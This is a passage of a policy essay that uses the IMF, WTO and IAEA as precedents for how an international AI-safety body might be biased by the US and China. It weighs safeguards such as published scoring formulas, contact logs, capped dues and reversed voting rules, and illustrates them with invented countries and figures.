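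With a finding every two years, it would lose 20 points a year and would be better off leaving. It would stay only if the body dropped at least half of these findings, which means making an exception at least once every four years. But suppose the other members, like Kaldoria in the earlier IMF example, will accept at most one exception every five years. Then no rate of exceptions would keep everyone in. The numbers are invented, but they show why a bargain that can work for lending may fail when the organization's main job is to restrain its strongest members.

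Influence over such decisions would also be harder to detect. Researchers studying the IMF can compare how it treats the same borrower in years when that borrower matters to the United States and years when it doesn't. Most advanced AI comes from companies in two countries, both of which matter every year. If the body treated American models more leniently than Chinese ones, a researcher could not easily tell favoritism from a real difference in the companies' safety practices.

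### Two rival powers

The IMF has had one leading state for its whole history, while an AI body would probably have two rival ones. This could change the direction of the influence as well as its size. Under Stone's theory, the United States intervenes at the IMF to soften programs. In an AI body, each power would want leniency for its own companies and strictness for the other's.

Under the MIRI draft, any training run between the lower and upper limits would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. A Chinese inspector might refuse an American company's request because it was unsafe or because a delay would help Chinese companies, and could give the same written reasons in both cases.

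But rivalry could also discourage biased assessments. If staff passed an American model that should have failed, Chinese officials would have the motive, and perhaps the intelligence information, to expose it. No IMF member watches the Fund's staff so closely on behalf of the countries that get worse terms. The MIRI draft explicitly supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts. Trager and colleagues also expect some leading states to check other countries themselves, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for air safety.

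The two powers might also cooperate against everyone else's interests. China could let an American exemption pass in return for one of its own, and neither country would need to pressure the staff. The other members, which would have no vote on the initial council, would bear the added risk.

Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council, which include both countries, share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in stopping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. These shared interests would likely produce a body that is strict with third countries and weak toward the two leaders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA verifies only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, is a precedent. The lending evidence would apply most directly to such a body, because its judgments, like lending decisions, would concern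 client countries. Verania, for example, might get a generous exemption because of its air base.

Two theories of the IMF make different predictions about how much freedom an AI body's staff would have. Copelovitch argues that staff have more room to decide when the large shareholders disagree. Stone expects governments to delegate little where their conflict is lasting. Both could be right, but about different stages. Rivals may give a new body few powers at the start, and its staff may then have considerable freedom in using them because the two sides cannot agree on instructions.

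Events up to late 2026 fit Stone's prediction. The two governments have agreed to exchange testing methods and incident reports, which requires no independent staff, and Trump has rejected global rules. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that powerful countries' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or atomic power. But there are other explanations. The Trump administration has left dozens of international bodies that have nothing to do with China, and governments have had only a few years to negotiate about advanced AI. The IAEA began work in 1957, during the Cold War, so lasting rivalry does not always prevent delegation.

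### Safeguards and their costs

An AI body's founders could close some of these channels in advance, but each remedy has a drawback. The remedies below are inferences from the lenders' experience, and nobody has tried them on an AI body.

**Published formulas and overrides** would leave staff less room for judgment. The body could publish how it turns test scores into a risk rating and list every case in which staff chose a different rating and why. Outsiders could then test for favoritism, as Lang and Presbitero did with the debt ratings. In the invented case, they would see that staff had lowered the score from 33 to 29.

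A public list would expose bias slowly. If staff rated 30 percent of American models and 10 percent of others more mildly than the formula would, a researcher would need about 62 models in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the body rated ten of each a year, that would take more than six years, and the earliest models would be long out of use by then.

Publishing too much would also defeat the tests, because companies could train their models to do well on known tasks. Detailed tests of dangerous skills could help attackers, and Trager and colleagues warn that some standards would reveal the latest technical knowledge to competitors and rival governments. As a compromise, the body could publish the scoring rules and the overrides immediately but release the tasks only after replacing them.

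Contact logs would address early access, as at the IMF, but they would have to cover companies as well as governments. Publishing them might make governments share less intelligence. If China tipped off the body about a hidden American data center, it would not want the date and the official's name made public. In such cases, the body could delay publication for several years or publish only the number of contacts with each government.

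Compulsory dues from all members, with a cap on each share and a year's budget in reserve, would reduce donors' influence. A joint laboratory would also need a rule against relying on one country's chips, because a supplier could cut off computing time as easily as a donor could cut off money. The reserve would be expensive for a laboratory because chips lose value quickly. Large contributors may also refuse to pay for a body in which they have no more say than anyone else.

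Limiting the head to a single term would remove the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. Keeping staff away from cases that involve their own country or a recent employer would deprive the body of much of its expertise, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the American and Chinese companies that build them.

**Reversing the vote** would make elected seats less valuable. In the invented case, the finding fails if one of its seven supporters defects. If it instead stood unless eight of the 11 members voted to reject it, the United States would have to win over four more governments. China could defend the finding much more easily, so there would be less bidding. But the rule would also give the staff more power, and governments would have a stronger reason to influence them before the finding appeared, so it would need the contact log as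 well.

The World Trade Organization shows what can happen when a body becomes hard for its leading member to influence. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, objects. This stopped powerful states from blocking rulings against them. The United States complained for years that the judges who heard appeals were exceeding their authority, and administrations of both parties refused to approve new ones. Since December 2019, the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a government that loses a dispute can prevent the ruling from being adopted by appealing it.

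An AI body could reduce this danger by making it economically harmful to leave. Under the certification plan, members would restrict trade with countries outside, and each would have to write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. A country that left would then lose access to many markets at once. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow, and the strict version of the agreement could collapse.

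The middle powers that LaForge and Orr have in mind could keep such a system going without the United States or China if their combined markets were large enough. They could refuse to admit models that had not passed the system's tests. But they could not inspect training without the cooperation of the country where it takes place, and some of the worst risks might arise during training, before a company offers anything for sale.

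Founders who want both the United States and China to stay might do better to allow exceptions openly, as the IMF's evaluators proposed for very large loans. An AI body could let either country suspend a finding against one of its own companies for a limited time, as long as it did so publicly and gave reasons. This would let some dangerous models through. But the staff's finding would remain on the record, and Verania and Kaldoria could use it to decide whether to allow the model in their markets.
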